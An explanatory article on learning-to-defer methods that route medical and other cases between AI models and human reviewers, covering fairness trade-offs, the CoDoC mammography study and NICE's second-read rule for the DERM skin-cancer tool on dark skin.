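Suppose the invented clinic defers all 1,000 dark-skin photographs to a dermatologist who finds 85% of cancers and clears 90% of patients without cancer. The model makes 1,731 errors on light skin (23 missed cancers and 1,708 false alarms), and the dermatologist makes 102 on dark skin (6 missed cancers and 96 false alarms). The loss is 1,833 ÷ 10,000, or 18.3%. If the model decided every case, the loss would be 19.4%.

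The ideal rule defers a case when the reviewer is at least as likely to be right about it as the model:

P(*m* = *y*, given *x*) ≥ P(*h*(*x*) = *y*, given *x*)

If each review carries a penalty, the developer subtracts it from the reviewer's chance of being right before comparing that with the model's. Suppose the reviewer has an 85% chance of being right, the model has an 80% chance, and the penalty for a review is a tenth of the penalty for an error. The reviewer's figure drops to 75%, which is below the model's, so the case stays with the model.

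Madras and colleagues prove that if the reviewer is equally accurate on every case, the rule reduces to Chow's rule with a fixed penalty for abstaining. Learning to defer therefore improves on Chow's rule only when the reviewer is better at some kinds of case than others and the features show which kind a case is. The reviewer may also have information that the model lacks, such as how a mole feels to the touch. The routing rule can't use that information, but it can learn in which cases the information tends to help.

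Counting all errors equally is a poor choice for screening. Suppose a photograph has a 3% chance of showing cancer. The model's all-clear is 97% likely to be right and the dermatologist's decision about 90%, so the rule above leaves the case with the model. But suppose a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as 1, the expected harm is 3 for the all-clear, 0.97 for flagging the patient without review and 0.55 for deferring. Deferral is then the best option, unless the review itself costs more than 0.42. Mozannar and Sontag's general loss can include both these harms and the cost of review, but most of the experiments below count errors equally.

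### Why training needs a substitute for the loss

Developers usually train a model by making many small changes to its internal settings, each of which lowers the loss a little. That doesn't work here because a small change usually doesn't alter any answer or routing decision, so the number of errors stays the same.

Other training methods can fail too. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied the simplest case, in which the classifier and the routing rule each divide cases with a straight boundary. They proved that no efficient algorithm can be relied on to find a pair of boundaries that does noticeably better than a coin toss, even when some pair makes no errors. The proof assumes that NP ≠ RP, a standard conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly.

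Developers therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that is easier to reduce and should lead to few errors when it is small. Mozannar and Sontag built theirs by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. The clinic's model would divide 100% among "cancer", "no cancer" and "defer", and the option with the largest share would win. For each training case, the surrogate is

−log(share for the correct answer) − log(share for "defer")

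with the second term included only if the reviewer got that case right. Training raises the share for the correct answer in every case, and raises the share for "defer" in the kinds of case that the reviewer tends to get right.

Suppose a photograph has a 30% chance of showing cancer and the dermatologist has an 85% chance of being right. The surrogate is smallest when the shares are in the ratio 30 : 70 : 85, or 16% for cancer, 38% for no cancer and 46% for deferring. Deferring has the largest share, so the case goes to the dermatologist. The ideal rule also defers, because the dermatologist's 85% chance of being right is higher than the 70% chance that "no cancer" is correct. A surrogate whose minimum always agrees with the ideal rule is called *consistent*, and Mozannar and Sontag prove that theirs is.

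Consistency guarantees apply only when the model is flexible enough to represent the ideal rule. Mozannar and colleagues constructed an artificial task that a pair of straight boundaries could solve perfectly, and the earlier methods, including the 2020 surrogate, failed to find a good pair. They propose a new surrogate that does better on such tasks and an exact method for moderately sized datasets. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that several loss functions for more than one reviewer have inherited the 2020 surrogate's weakness.

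### Training in one stage or two

In one-stage training, the developer trains the classifier and the routing rule together. In two-stage training, the developer trains the classifier first, then trains a second model to predict when the reviewer will be right. The system sends each case to the classifier or the reviewer, whichever is more likely to be correct.

Two-stage training, which trains the classifier first and then the rule for sending cases to a reviewer, can waste a simple classifier's limited capacity. Mozannar and Sontag imagine two groups of cases and a reviewer who is perfect on the larger one. No single straight boundary works for both groups, so a classifier trained alone fits neither well. If the classifier and the rule are trained jointly, the classifier can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the reviewer. In 200 simulated tasks of this kind, joint training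 was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average, but only after the researchers stopped rewarding the classifier for cases that the reviewer got right. With the ordinary surrogate loss, which keeps that reward, the two approaches did equally well.

Joint training also helped when data were scarce. On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated reviewer who knew five of the categories, joint training reached 70% accuracy from 2,000 training images, compared with 62% for two-stage training.

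Joint training can leave the classifier weak on some subgroups. If the dermatologist is good at diagnosing conditions on dark skin, training may produce a classifier that is nearly useless for those cases, because the system sends them to the dermatologist and the classifier's answers don't count. The clinic then has no fallback when the dermatologist is ill. A deployer who plans to use joint training should test both the classifier alone and the combined system on each subgroup.

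Most deployers don't have this choice, because they buy a finished model and can't retrain it. They can still add a routing rule afterwards.

### Sending fewer cases to an unreliable reviewer

Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer on two datasets. They used one, covering about 11,000 American criminal defendants, to predict who would reoffend. They used the other, covering about 67,000 patients, to predict who had other serious illnesses that raise the risk of death. Real human decisions were hard to obtain, so the researchers simulated the human decision-maker with a second model that had extra information. This second model was wrong on 24% of defendants and 16% of patients, while a model without the extra information was wrong on 29% and 21%.

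In one experiment, researchers made the decision-maker unreliable for younger defendants and male patients by reversing 30% of its answers about them at random. This made it less accurate overall than the model. The system that learned to defer sent the decision-maker more cases involving older defendants and female patients, for whom it was still reliable, and fewer involving the other groups. A comparison system that ignored the decision-maker's accuracy favored the reliable groups much less.

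For defendants, learning to defer was more accurate than the comparison system at every rate of deferral. Its best versions also beat both the model and the decision-maker alone. The researchers then divided defendants into four subgroups by race and age, and patients into four by age and sex. The deferring systems that were most accurate overall also had the highest accuracy in their worst subgroup.

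The simulation makes the method look better than it would with real reviewers in one respect. For defendants, the simulated reviewer was also told whether the person went on to commit a violent offence. No judge could know this in advance, and it reveals the correct prediction for those who did. A real reviewer's strengths would be smaller and harder to predict from the case.

The results also show how learning to defer can conflict with group-based routing. A clinic whose model performs worse on dark skin wants more human review of those photographs, but if its dermatologist is even less accurate on them than the model, a learned rule will send her fewer. That is the right choice between the two, but it still leaves patients with dark skin with a poor model, so the clinic needs a better model or a better reviewer.

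### How a fair model and a fair reviewer can be unfair together

A system can treat groups unequally even if the model and the reviewer each treat them equally. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) shows this with four equally common cases. In the version below, all four are patients who have the disease.

| Patient | Group | Model | Reviewer | Result with the best routing |
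|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Finds it | Misses it | Found, by the model |
| 2 | A | Misses it | Finds it | Found, by the reviewer |
| 3 | B | Finds it | Finds it | Found, by either |
| 4 | B | Misses it | Misses it | Missed, by either |

The model detects half of the disease cases in each group, and so does the reviewer. The best routing detects every case in group A, where they miss different cases, but only half in group B, where they miss the same ones. Separate audits of the model and the reviewer would find no gap between the groups, because neither audit would show how their errors overlap.

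Nobody in group B is worse off than before. With this model and this reviewer, the only way to make the groups equal is to miss one of the patients in group A, which helps no one. The gap still matters because it shows that group B needs a different reviewer or test.

Mozannar and Sontag saw something similar with 24,783 real tweets, which a model classified as hate speech, other offensive language or neither. They measured bias as the difference in false-alarm rates between tweets that software identified as African-American English and all other tweets. The model's bias was 0.226. A simulated reviewer who was 90% accurate on both groups of tweets had a bias of only 0.03, but two-stage routing between the model and this reviewer had a bias of 0.449, about twice the model's. With a reviewer who was less accurate on the other tweets, the combined bias fell to 0.151. Their own one-stage method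 was not significantly less biased than two-stage routing.

### How a fairness constraint changes the rule

A developer can require the combined system to keep a gap between groups below a set limit. Charusaie and Samadi derive the most accurate routing rule under that constraint. If the limit applies to the gap in sensitivity, the rule adds a bonus, *b*, for each cancer found in the group with lower sensitivity and subtracts a penalty for each one found in the other group. It then picks the option with the highest score.

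The adjustment for each group is inversely proportional to its number of true cases. With 40 cancers on dark skin and 460 on light skin, if the bonus for dark skin is 1, the penalty for light skin is 0.087. The table applies these adjustments to a photograph with a 10% chance of cancer and the same dermatologist as before.

| Option | Score | No constraint | Dark skin (*b* = 1) | Light skin (*b* = −0.087) |
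|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the all-clear | P(no cancer) | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Flag without review | (1 + *b*) × P(cancer) | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.091 |
| Defer | P(dermatologist is right) + *b* × P(cancer that she finds) | 0.895 | 0.980 | 0.888 |

Without the constraint, the photograph stays with the model by a narrow margin. With it, the photograph goes to the dermatologist if the patient has dark skin and stays with the model if the patient has light skin. The developer tunes *b* on held-out cases until the gap is within the limit.

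The constraint also changes the threshold at which the model flags a patient, so a developer can't make the classifier fair first and add the routing rule later. The rule also depends on the patient's group being available at the time of the decision, so the problems with records described earlier apply here too.

The bonus depends on the kind of equality the developer chooses. Under *demographic parity*, which requires equal rates of positive answers in each group, the rule gives credit for every positive answer from the reviewer, correct or not. In the clinic, a false alarm on dark skin would earn as much credit as a detected cancer.

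Charusaie and Samadi tested the method on the reoffending data, using human predictions for 1,000 defendants, and on American census data with a simulated reviewer. On the reoffending data, the method could reach smaller gaps between white and non-white defendants than two earlier methods, but it was not clearly more accurate when the size of the gap didn't matter. On the census data, it kept the gap within the chosen limits on new cases.

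### Choosing among several reviewers

Most organisations have more than one reviewer, and each may be more accurate for different groups. In *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021) train a system that weights every reviewer and the model itself for each case, then decides by weighted vote. They also tried two fairer versions. One gives each group equal importance in training, regardless of its size. The other, like group DRO, prioritises the group for which the system performs worst. Both need group labels for the training data but not for new cases.

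They first used about 25,000 tweets and 20 simulated reviewers, of whom 15 were less accurate on African-American English and five were less accurate on other tweets. They then paid 170 real people to label 1,471 tweets, with about ten people labeling each one. The table shows accuracy on each kind of tweet.

| System | Simulated reviewers: African-American English | Simulated reviewers: other | Real reviewers: African-American English | Real reviewers: other |
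|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 96% | 86% | 80% | 76% |
| Weighted vote | 97% | 89% | 83% | 87% |
| Weighted vote, groups count equally | 98% | 92% | 81% | 87% |
| Weighted vote, worst group first | 97% | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Prioritising the group with the worst results almost closed the gap between groups and raised overall accuracy with simulated reviewers, but neither fairness method improved on the ordinary weighted vote with real people. The vote raised accuracy for tweets in African-American English, but raised it much more for other tweets, so a four-point gap in favour of African-American English became a four-point gap against it.

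The real reviewers did differ in useful ways, with individual accuracy ranging from 38% to 98%. Of the 170 reviewers, 75 were more accurate on tweets in African-American English, by an average of 7.1 points, and 92 were more accurate on other tweets, by an average of 8.5 points. But each had labelled only 50 to 100 tweets, which gave the system little to learn from. With the vote limited to a committee, the system did no better than the model alone until the committee had about 60 members, though only about ten of the 170 people had labelled each tweet. A plain majority vote of everyone who had labelled a tweet was right about 87% of the time, compared with 85% for the weighted vote.

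A clinic with two or three dermatologists is in a better position, because each can build up a record of thousands of decisions. If one finds 88% of cancers on dark skin and another finds 75%, the clinic can see the difference after a few years and send photographs of dark skin to the first, with little need for a learned rule.

### CoDoC, a test on past medical images

The largest medical test of learned deferral so far used CoDoC, a system from Google and its research lab DeepMind. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an add-on for a diagnostic model that the hospital can't change. CoDoC learns from the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis (for example, from a biopsy) for each past case, and never uses the image.

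CoDoC uses these records to estimate how accurate the model and the clinician are at each score. It then finds the range of scores in which the clinician does better than the model, and sends the clinician any new case with a score in that range. The hospital chooses how to weigh sensitivity against specificity. Past cases include few cancers, so many different ranges can look equally good. To address this, CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing gave better results on new cases when there was little data for tuning, but made no difference with large datasets.

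The main test used mammograms of 25,856 women from two English screening centres. Of these women, 414 had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. In British practice, two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. The table shows CoDoC tuned to favour either sensitivity or specificity.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First human reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
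| CoDoC with the first reader, favouring sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with the first reader, favouring specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, favouring sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, favouring specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

Compared with double reading, the version that favours sensitivity would have found about 14 more of the 414 cancers and raised about 250 more false alarms. The version that favours specificity would have avoided about 200 false alarms and found about three more cancers. The researchers judged the first version no worse than double reading on specificity, despite a one-point loss, because they had set a margin of five points. That margin is generous when nearly everyone screened is healthy.

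The researchers also tested CoDoC with five commercial products that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using data from 23,954 people in Dhaka. CoDoC improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the products, but not for the two best. To find out whether a better rule could have helped those two, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate ranges of scores and tuned it on the test cases, which would normally be invalid. Even then, there was almost no gain. A hospital can run the same check on its own records and give up on score-based deferral for a model if the result is this poor.

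The researchers broke down the English results by age and breast density. In every subgroup, CoDoC improved on the model and the first reader in sensitivity, specificity or both. Among women over 70, the model's specificity was significantly worse than the reader's. CoDoC deferred more of these women's mammograms, although it had no access to their ages. This recovered much of the lost specificity, but CoDoC did not beat the reader on that measure.

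This is encouraging for deployers who lack reliable group labels, but CoDoC's decision depends only on the score, so two women with the same score get the same routing, whatever their age. It deferred older women's cases more often because more of their scores fell in the range for deferral. Like other confidence-based rules, it is also likely to fail to defer confident errors, such as the clinic's cancer case that scored 0.02.

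All these results come from old records. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), two of the developers, describe the research as "purely theoretical" in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* and say that it did not take place in real clinical settings. The clinicians had read the images as part of their ordinary work, not as cases passed to them by a model. People's accuracy can change when they know that a model has passed them a case, or when the mix of cases changes, as the experiments on human reviewers showed.

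Other researchers have since applied the idea to other diseases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring, in which radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at recognising early scarring. Choosing between them case by case reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

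### Too few examples to learn from

Learning to defer requires more data than training an ordinary model. Mozannar and colleagues stress that the developer needs both the reviewer's answer and the correct answer for each training case. They therefore recommend simple models, which can learn from fewer cases.

A small subgroup gives a learned rule few examples to learn from. The clinic's model misses 16 cancers on dark skin in a year, and the dermatologist would find between 10 and 16 of them, depending on how much the dermatologist's errors overlap with the model's. The rule would have to learn what those photographs have in common. Learning this would also reduce an ordinary loss only slightly, because the loss averages over all cases and only a tenth of them are on dark skin. Deferring the whole group takes more of the dermatologist's time, but it doesn't depend on finding such a pattern.

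CoDoC typically needs only a few hundred training examples, according to Dvijotham and Cemgil. But a few hundred cases from the whole population may include too few from a subgroup to show whether the chosen range of scores suits that subgroup.

When a reviewer has answered only some of the cases, a model can be trained to predict the missing answers. Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for 5,000 photographs of everyday objects and animals and none for another 50,000. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict when a person would be wrong, and used its predictions for the rest. The combined system was right on 96.3% of new images, compared with 95.1% for two-stage training. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method that handles missing answers and also controls how work is divided among reviewers. Such predictions can be unreliable for a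 subgroup with few recorded answers. If nearly all the dermatologist's recorded answers are for light skin, the predictions for dark skin will mostly reflect how well she does on light skin.

### When reviewers are overloaded, replaced or change

A system that learns who the best reviewer is will tend to send that person every case. In Keswani and colleagues' simulation, one older method reached 96% accuracy by picking the most accurate reviewers in advance and sending them every case. To spread the load, the researchers ignored each reviewer's answers at random for a fifth of the training cases, so that the system learned to rely on others as well. Workloads can still become unmanageable. If only one dermatologist in a clinic is good with dark skin, she may still get most of those patients, and the fatigue that Zhang and colleagues simulated could then make her less accurate.

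It is also hard to decide which cases to send to new reviewers, because the system has no record of their strengths. Keswani and colleagues suggest dividing cases into types and training the system to pick a type of expertise instead of a particular person. A clinic could then assign a new dermatologist to a type of expertise without retraining the system. CoDoC avoids the problem by treating readers as interchangeable. In the English data, it improved the sensitivity or specificity of every reader whose decisions it had not trained on, with average gains of 5.4 points in sensitivity and 0.9 points in specificity. This is good evidence that the approach works in screening programmes whose readers have similar training, but it doesn't show that a new reader will do equally well in every subgroup.

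Reviewers also get better or worse over time. If the share of cancers on dark skin that the clinic's dermatologist finds fell from 85% to 55%, she would miss 18 of the 40, two more than the model. A rule trained on her old decisions would still send her the photographs. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) is about systems that keep learning while their reviewers vary.

Such a system still needs new evidence about how well its reviewers perform. When the model decides a case alone, nobody finds out what the dermatologist would have said, so the clinic can't tell whether she has become better than the model at that kind of case. The clinic can get this evidence from the same random audits and old photographs that it uses to test the model, as long as the dermatologist gives her own answer on each case.

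## How have health services used group-based review?

A learned routing rule needs many past cases from a group, so it can't help a group with hardly any data. England's National Health Service (NHS) faced this problem with DERM, a tool that checks photographs of skin lesions for cancer and can clear patients without a doctor seeing them. The NHS chose a simple group-based rule, under which a professional should check DERM's all-clear for patients with black or brown skin before the hospital acts on it.

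The London company Skin Analytics makes DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy). In October 2026, 25 NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals) were already using it, and all 18 trusts in the South East were due to start that autumn, according to *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### How a patient moves through the pathway

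A GP who suspects skin cancer refers the patient to an urgent pathway, which should diagnose cancer or rule it out within 28 days. In 2023/24, more than 650,000 people joined the pathway and 120,000 did not get an answer in time, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. Only 6% of these referrals lead to a cancer diagnosis, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use.

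The patient's first appointment is at an imaging clinic, where staff obtain consent, take a medical history and photograph the lesion through a dermoscope, according to Skin Analytics' *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022). The software, DERM, checks that the picture shows skin and is not too dark or blurred. It then gives the lesion one of seven labels, which cover three cancers, three pre-cancerous conditions and benign lesions. If a lesion fits more than one label, DERM picks the most serious.

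When DERM labels a lesion as cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist looks at the images and decides what happens next. If it labels the lesion as benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway, with advice to watch the lesion and come back if it changes. DERM therefore decides alone only when it clears a lesion, and the second read for dark skin covers only those cases. The invented clinic does the same with its second read of the 784 dark-skin photographs that its model cleared.

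### How NICE arrived at the rule

NICE's draft guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (August 2024), would have kept DERM out of routine NHS care until more research was done. DERM detected 95% of melanomas in the company's data, so the committee pointed out that it could wrongly discharge 1 in 20 people with melanoma. A second read might catch some of them, but it might also use up the staff time that DERM was supposed to free. The committee also wanted more research on patients with black or brown skin. It proposed no separate review rule for them because it was not recommending routine use for anyone.

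The draft drew formal objections that NICE had not followed its own process, and a panel agreed. The panel decided that, given the committee's findings, NICE should have allowed DERM under its framework for early assessments while the company gathered more evidence. The final guidance of May 2025 therefore lets the NHS use DERM for three years. To reduce the risk of missed cancers, NICE recommends a professional's review for people with black or brown skin and regular monitoring of DERM's accuracy, with wider human review where necessary.

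The evidence on dark skin hardly changed between the two documents. Both report that DERM missed no cancers in the company's data on Fitzpatrick types V and VI, and both say there is too little of this data. The review rule allowed NICE to release the tool before anyone had established how well it works on dark skin.

NHS England also recommends a second read for patients with black or brown skin, because they make up few of the cases so far, although it says DERM performs similarly on their skin and in the broader population. These patients should get the second read throughout the three years. For everyone else, a hospital should consider starting with second reads and can drop them once it is confident in how its staff use the tool.

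The rule thus responds to limited evidence, since nobody has shown that DERM misses more cancers on dark skin. In the invented clinic, patients over 90 are the closest comparison. The model flagged all six of their cancers, which was encouraging but proved little.

Hospitals don't have to follow NICE's recommendations. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes them as guidance that each hospital can consider locally, and calls NICE's position "cautious but understandable".

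### How much evidence there is on dark skin

According to NICE, people with black skin made up 0% of participants in one of the main studies of DERM and 1% in another. In the company's data from NHS hospitals, Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI accounted for only 3% of the lesions with a confirmed diagnosis. Better recruitment would only partly fix this, because skin cancer is rare in these groups. Black and Asian people account for less than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses in the UK.

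Skin Analytics says that DERM has correctly identified every melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma it has assessed in skin types V and VI since 2020. This is more reassuring the more cancers there were, but the company's page on skin tone doesn't give the number. Its other figures allow a rough estimate. Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* reports that DERM detected 98% of 9,742 cancers between December 2023 and November 2025. If 0.5% of those were on dark skin, there were about 49. Detecting all 49 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 6%, three times the overall rate.

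The company gave a larger total for the period since 2020, telling The Next Web (Stanciuc's outlet) and other media that DERM had found more than 25,000 cancers. The same share of these would be about 125 cancers on dark skin, which would lower the limit on the miss rate to 2.4%. Without a published count of cancers on dark skin, the record could already be fairly good evidence, or it could fall short of the 59 cancers needed to show a miss rate below 5%.

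Even a large count would have gaps. DERM doesn't assess lesions on the palms, soles or under the nails, where a larger share of melanomas occur in people with darker skin than in people with lighter skin. The record also covers several versions of the software, and a clean record for older versions is weaker evidence about a new one. Skin Analytics' *Instructions for Use* (2026) are for version 5, which can combine close-up dermoscope images with ordinary photographs. Their accuracy table for this version gives separate results for each type of lesion and image, but not for each skin type.

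Another of the company's figures is even weaker evidence of how DERM performs on dark skin. McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues report in *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence* that 99.5% of DERM's all-clears are right. But if cancer is rare in a group, even a poor tool will be right in nearly all the all-clears it gives that group. Suppose 10 of 2,000 patients have cancer. A tool that missed five of the cancers and cleared 80% of the other patients would still be right in 99.7% of its all-clears.

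Independent research since the guidance has not filled the gap. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital department in north-west England. Only 16 came from patients recorded as Asian and four from patients recorded as African. The department had no ethnicity on record for another 195.

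### What has to happen before the review ends

The three years end in May 2028, when the company has to submit its evidence. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) lists DERM's accuracy on black and brown skin as essential, so the committee can't recommend the tool for routine use without that evidence. NICE can also withdraw the guidance early if data collection falls behind. The company could therefore lose its approval for all patients if data on a small group are missing, which gives it a strong reason to collect them. This arrangement also avoids the risk that the tool goes back to being used on that group without review just because a date has passed.

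A weakness of the plan is that it asks for accuracy data on types V and VI but sets no minimum number of cancers and no maximum miss rate. In 2028 the committee will have to decide, after seeing the results, whether, say, 80 cancers and one miss is good enough.

NICE revised the plan in March 2026. It downgraded one question, how DERM compares with dermatologists who assess images remotely, from essential to helpful. It kept accuracy on dark skin as an essential question and still rates the evidence on it as "limited". Skin Analytics lists a multicentre study of DERM across darker skin tones among its publications, so more data may become available.

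According to Skin Analytics, hospitals have no duty to help collect the evidence unless they agree to. The South East's rollout is due to run for three years from autumn 2026, well past the end of NICE's evidence period. If NICE withdraws its support for DERM in 2028, the 18 trusts involved may have to change their plans partway through.

With a second read, DERM at least still labels every lesion, so the company can compare its labels with the reader's findings and any biopsy results. If the NHS had stopped using DERM for these patients, someone would have had to run the tool in the background, without using its results in their care, to learn anything about its accuracy for them.

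### What second readers change

When Skin Analytics' software, DERM, would discharge a patient whose recorded skin type is V or VI, the system automatically sends the case to a clinician, who may work for the NHS or for the company. Skin Analytics says this happens for about 2% to 4% of all patients.

That definition leaves out some people with brown skin. The automatic review starts at type V, but NICE describes the evidence for DERM as coming mainly from types I to III. By NICE's account, then, patients with type IV skin do not get the extra review even though there is less evidence for their group. The manufacturer, however, includes type IV among the skin types on which it has mostly evaluated DERM. NICE's clinical experts would prefer studies to measure skin colour with a spectrophotometer, which is more accurate than grading by the Fitzpatrick scale.

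Second readers at two NHS trusts overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed. Few of DERM's all-clears turn out to be wrong, so most of those patients can't have had cancer, and the main effect was to keep people without cancer on the urgent pathway. But the readers probably also caught some cancers. NICE's external assessors estimated that if DERM alone has a sensitivity of 95%, human review could raise it to around 98%. That would reduce missed cancers from five in every 100 to about two, so readers would find about 60% of the cancers DERM misses. The estimate is for patients in general, and readers might find a larger or smaller share on dark skin.

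Earnshaw and colleagues describe one hospital where a dermatologist checked every discharge that DERM proposed, whatever the patient's skin tone.

| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| DERM gave a diagnosis and a dermatologist reviewed it remotely | 311 |
| Reviewer agreed to discharge | 231 |
| Reviewer sent the patient for an in-person appointment | 80 |
| Of these, patients who had a biopsy | 35 |
| Cancers that DERM had called benign | 4 |

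The reviewers overturned 26% of the proposed discharges, a smaller share than at the two trusts in NICE's guidance. They found four cancers, one for every 20 in-person appointments. One was a squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread, and three were basal cell carcinomas, which are usually much less dangerous. The 231 discharged patients were not given follow-up biopsies, so the study can't show how many cancers both DERM and the reviewer missed.

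How much human review a patient gets also depends on how the hospital treats DERM's other labels. In three more patients, DERM labelled a cancer as actinic keratosis, a pre-cancerous condition. One of these cancers was an invasive melanoma. All three patients saw a dermatologist because this hospital sends cases with that label to its clinic, but a hospital that gave the label low priority might have found the cancers much later.

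### What a second read costs

A DERM assessment costs £30 per referral, according to NICE. Remote review of the images by NHS staff adds £8.20. Hospitals that share biopsy results with the company can get a discounted total of £35.90. A second read by one of the company's own dermatologists costs an extra £17.

At these prices, a group-based rule costs much less than reviewing everyone. For a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals, Skin Analytics estimates that second reads of all DERM's proposed discharges would cost about £60,000 and take as much dermatologist time as about 900 appointments. Giving second reads only to patients with skin types V and VI would require 200 to 400 reads, costing £3,400 to £6,800 at £17 each. Skin Analytics sells DERM and has an interest in making human review look expensive, but the gap would still be large if its estimate were too high.

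If readers overturned 40% to 50% of 200 to 400 discharges, as they did at the two trusts, another 80 to 200 patients would stay on the urgent pathway. At DERM's general rate, one or two of those discharges would be missed cancers, and probably fewer because skin cancer is much rarer in these groups. The review may therefore find a cancer only once every year or two at such a trust. It would also show whether DERM was right about the patients whose discharge was overturned, because they get a closer look.

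### Whether the reviewers are better than DERM

Skin Analytics told NICE that a third of high-risk skin cancers wrongly end up on non-urgent pathways, where patients may wait up to 12 months, and that this happens more often to Black and Asian patients. The company attributes the disparity to healthcare professionals assessing these patients' skin less accurately.

Skin Analytics is more careful on its page about skin tone, where it says that later diagnosis in people with darker skin means either that clinicians are less accurate or that patients have a problem with access. Late diagnosis alone can't show which, because a patient who waits a year to see a GP will be diagnosed late even if every doctor then makes the right decision.

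The wrong referrals are also better evidence about GPs than about second readers. GPs choose between the urgent and routine pathways before DERM assesses the lesion, while the second reader at a hospital is normally a dermatologist. In the experiment described earlier, dermatologists were also less accurate on dark skin, but their accuracy fell by a smaller proportion than primary-care doctors' did.

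If the company is also right about dermatologists, that would be a good argument against deferral. It would be a much weaker argument against a second read of DERM's all-clears, because a second read can't make the hospital miss more cancers than DERM would alone.

The company's argument does support using DERM earlier. If GPs send too many dark-skinned patients with cancer to the routine pathway, an AI check before referral might move some of them to the urgent one. A second read within the urgent pathway can't help patients who are never referred to it. NICE's assessment covered only patients GPs had already referred urgently.

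Others think a review rule for one group doesn't go far enough. Lay members of NICE's committee preferred face-to-face assessment and were particularly worried about DERM working without a professional's review. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude from the four missed cancers that it may be premature to remove human checks for any patient. Tamara Griffiths, president of the British Association of Dermatologists, has called for "a clear regulatory framework and appropriate clinical input" as the NHS adopts AI tools.

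The results from Earnshaw's hospital don't clearly favour either dermatologists or DERM. Among lesions that went to biopsy, DERM flagged 95.3% of the cancers, while dermatologists named cancer as their leading diagnosis in 88.5%. The dermatologists had been suspicious enough to order a biopsy in every case, so their figure understates how many cancers they would have caught. They were far better at recognising harmless lesions, with a specificity of 61% against DERM's 21%. Since the two make different errors, there is a reasonable case for using both. Whether to use both for every patient depends mostly on whether the NHS has enough dermatologists.

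### Exclusions and warnings in other rules

Many rules that treat groups differently don't require anyone to review the model's answer. Some exclude certain patients or lesions from the model's use, and others only tell the user to be careful. DERM has both of these kinds as well as rules that require review, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) attached a warning to a similar device for primary care.

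| Patients or lesions | Rule | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| DERM: patients under 18 | Staff should not use DERM | Exclusion |
| DERM: palms, soles, nails, eyes and mucous membranes | Staff should not use DERM, and a dermatologist assesses the lesion | Exclusion with deferral |
| DERM: ulcerated or previously biopsied lesions, or lesions under hair, tattoos or scars | The same | Exclusion with deferral |
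| DERM: patients with four or more lesions, at Earnshaw's hospital | DERM does not assess them | Exclusion |
| DERM: black or brown skin | A professional checks each proposed discharge | Group-based second read |
| DERM: Fitzpatrick types V and VI, in the maker's instructions | "Use with caution" | Warning |
| US primary-care device: types IV to VI | The FDA advises caution | Warning |

Exclusions send far more cases to people than the group-based rule does. In Skin Analytics' NHS data, about 25% of lesions on the urgent pathway were not eligible for DERM, compared with the 2% to 4% of patients who get a second read because of their skin type. An exclusion protects patients only if someone else assesses them. The company says its system automatically sends lesions that DERM can't assess to a dermatologist. A hospital that offers a breast cancer model only to women likewise has to decide what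 care men get instead.

The exclusion for palms and soles works partly like a rule about ethnicity. According to NICE, people from Black and Asian backgrounds are more likely to have lesions there, and those lesions carry a higher risk of cancer. More of these patients therefore go straight to a dermatologist. Staff can apply the rule by checking where the lesion is, without recording anyone's ethnicity or grading their skin.

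DERM's makers warn users to be cautious with skin types V and VI because they have tested the tool mostly on types I to IV. But when DERM discharges a patient on its own, no clinician sees the result to exercise that caution. The hospital therefore has to turn the warning into a rule beforehand, and NICE's second read is one such rule.

DermaSensor, a US device that measures how a lesion scatters light, helps primary-care doctors decide about a patient in front of them, so its user can act on a warning. When the FDA authorised it in 2024, the agency advised caution because, as with DERM, data on sensitivity were limited for skin types IV to VI, according to *Man, Machine, or Both?*. An earlier analysis had found little variation between skin types, according to *Dermasensor device improves skin cancer detection across skin tones* (Boyle, 2023). Faced with similar uncertainty, NICE asked for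 a second person to check the result, while the FDA left the doctor to decide how much to trust the device.

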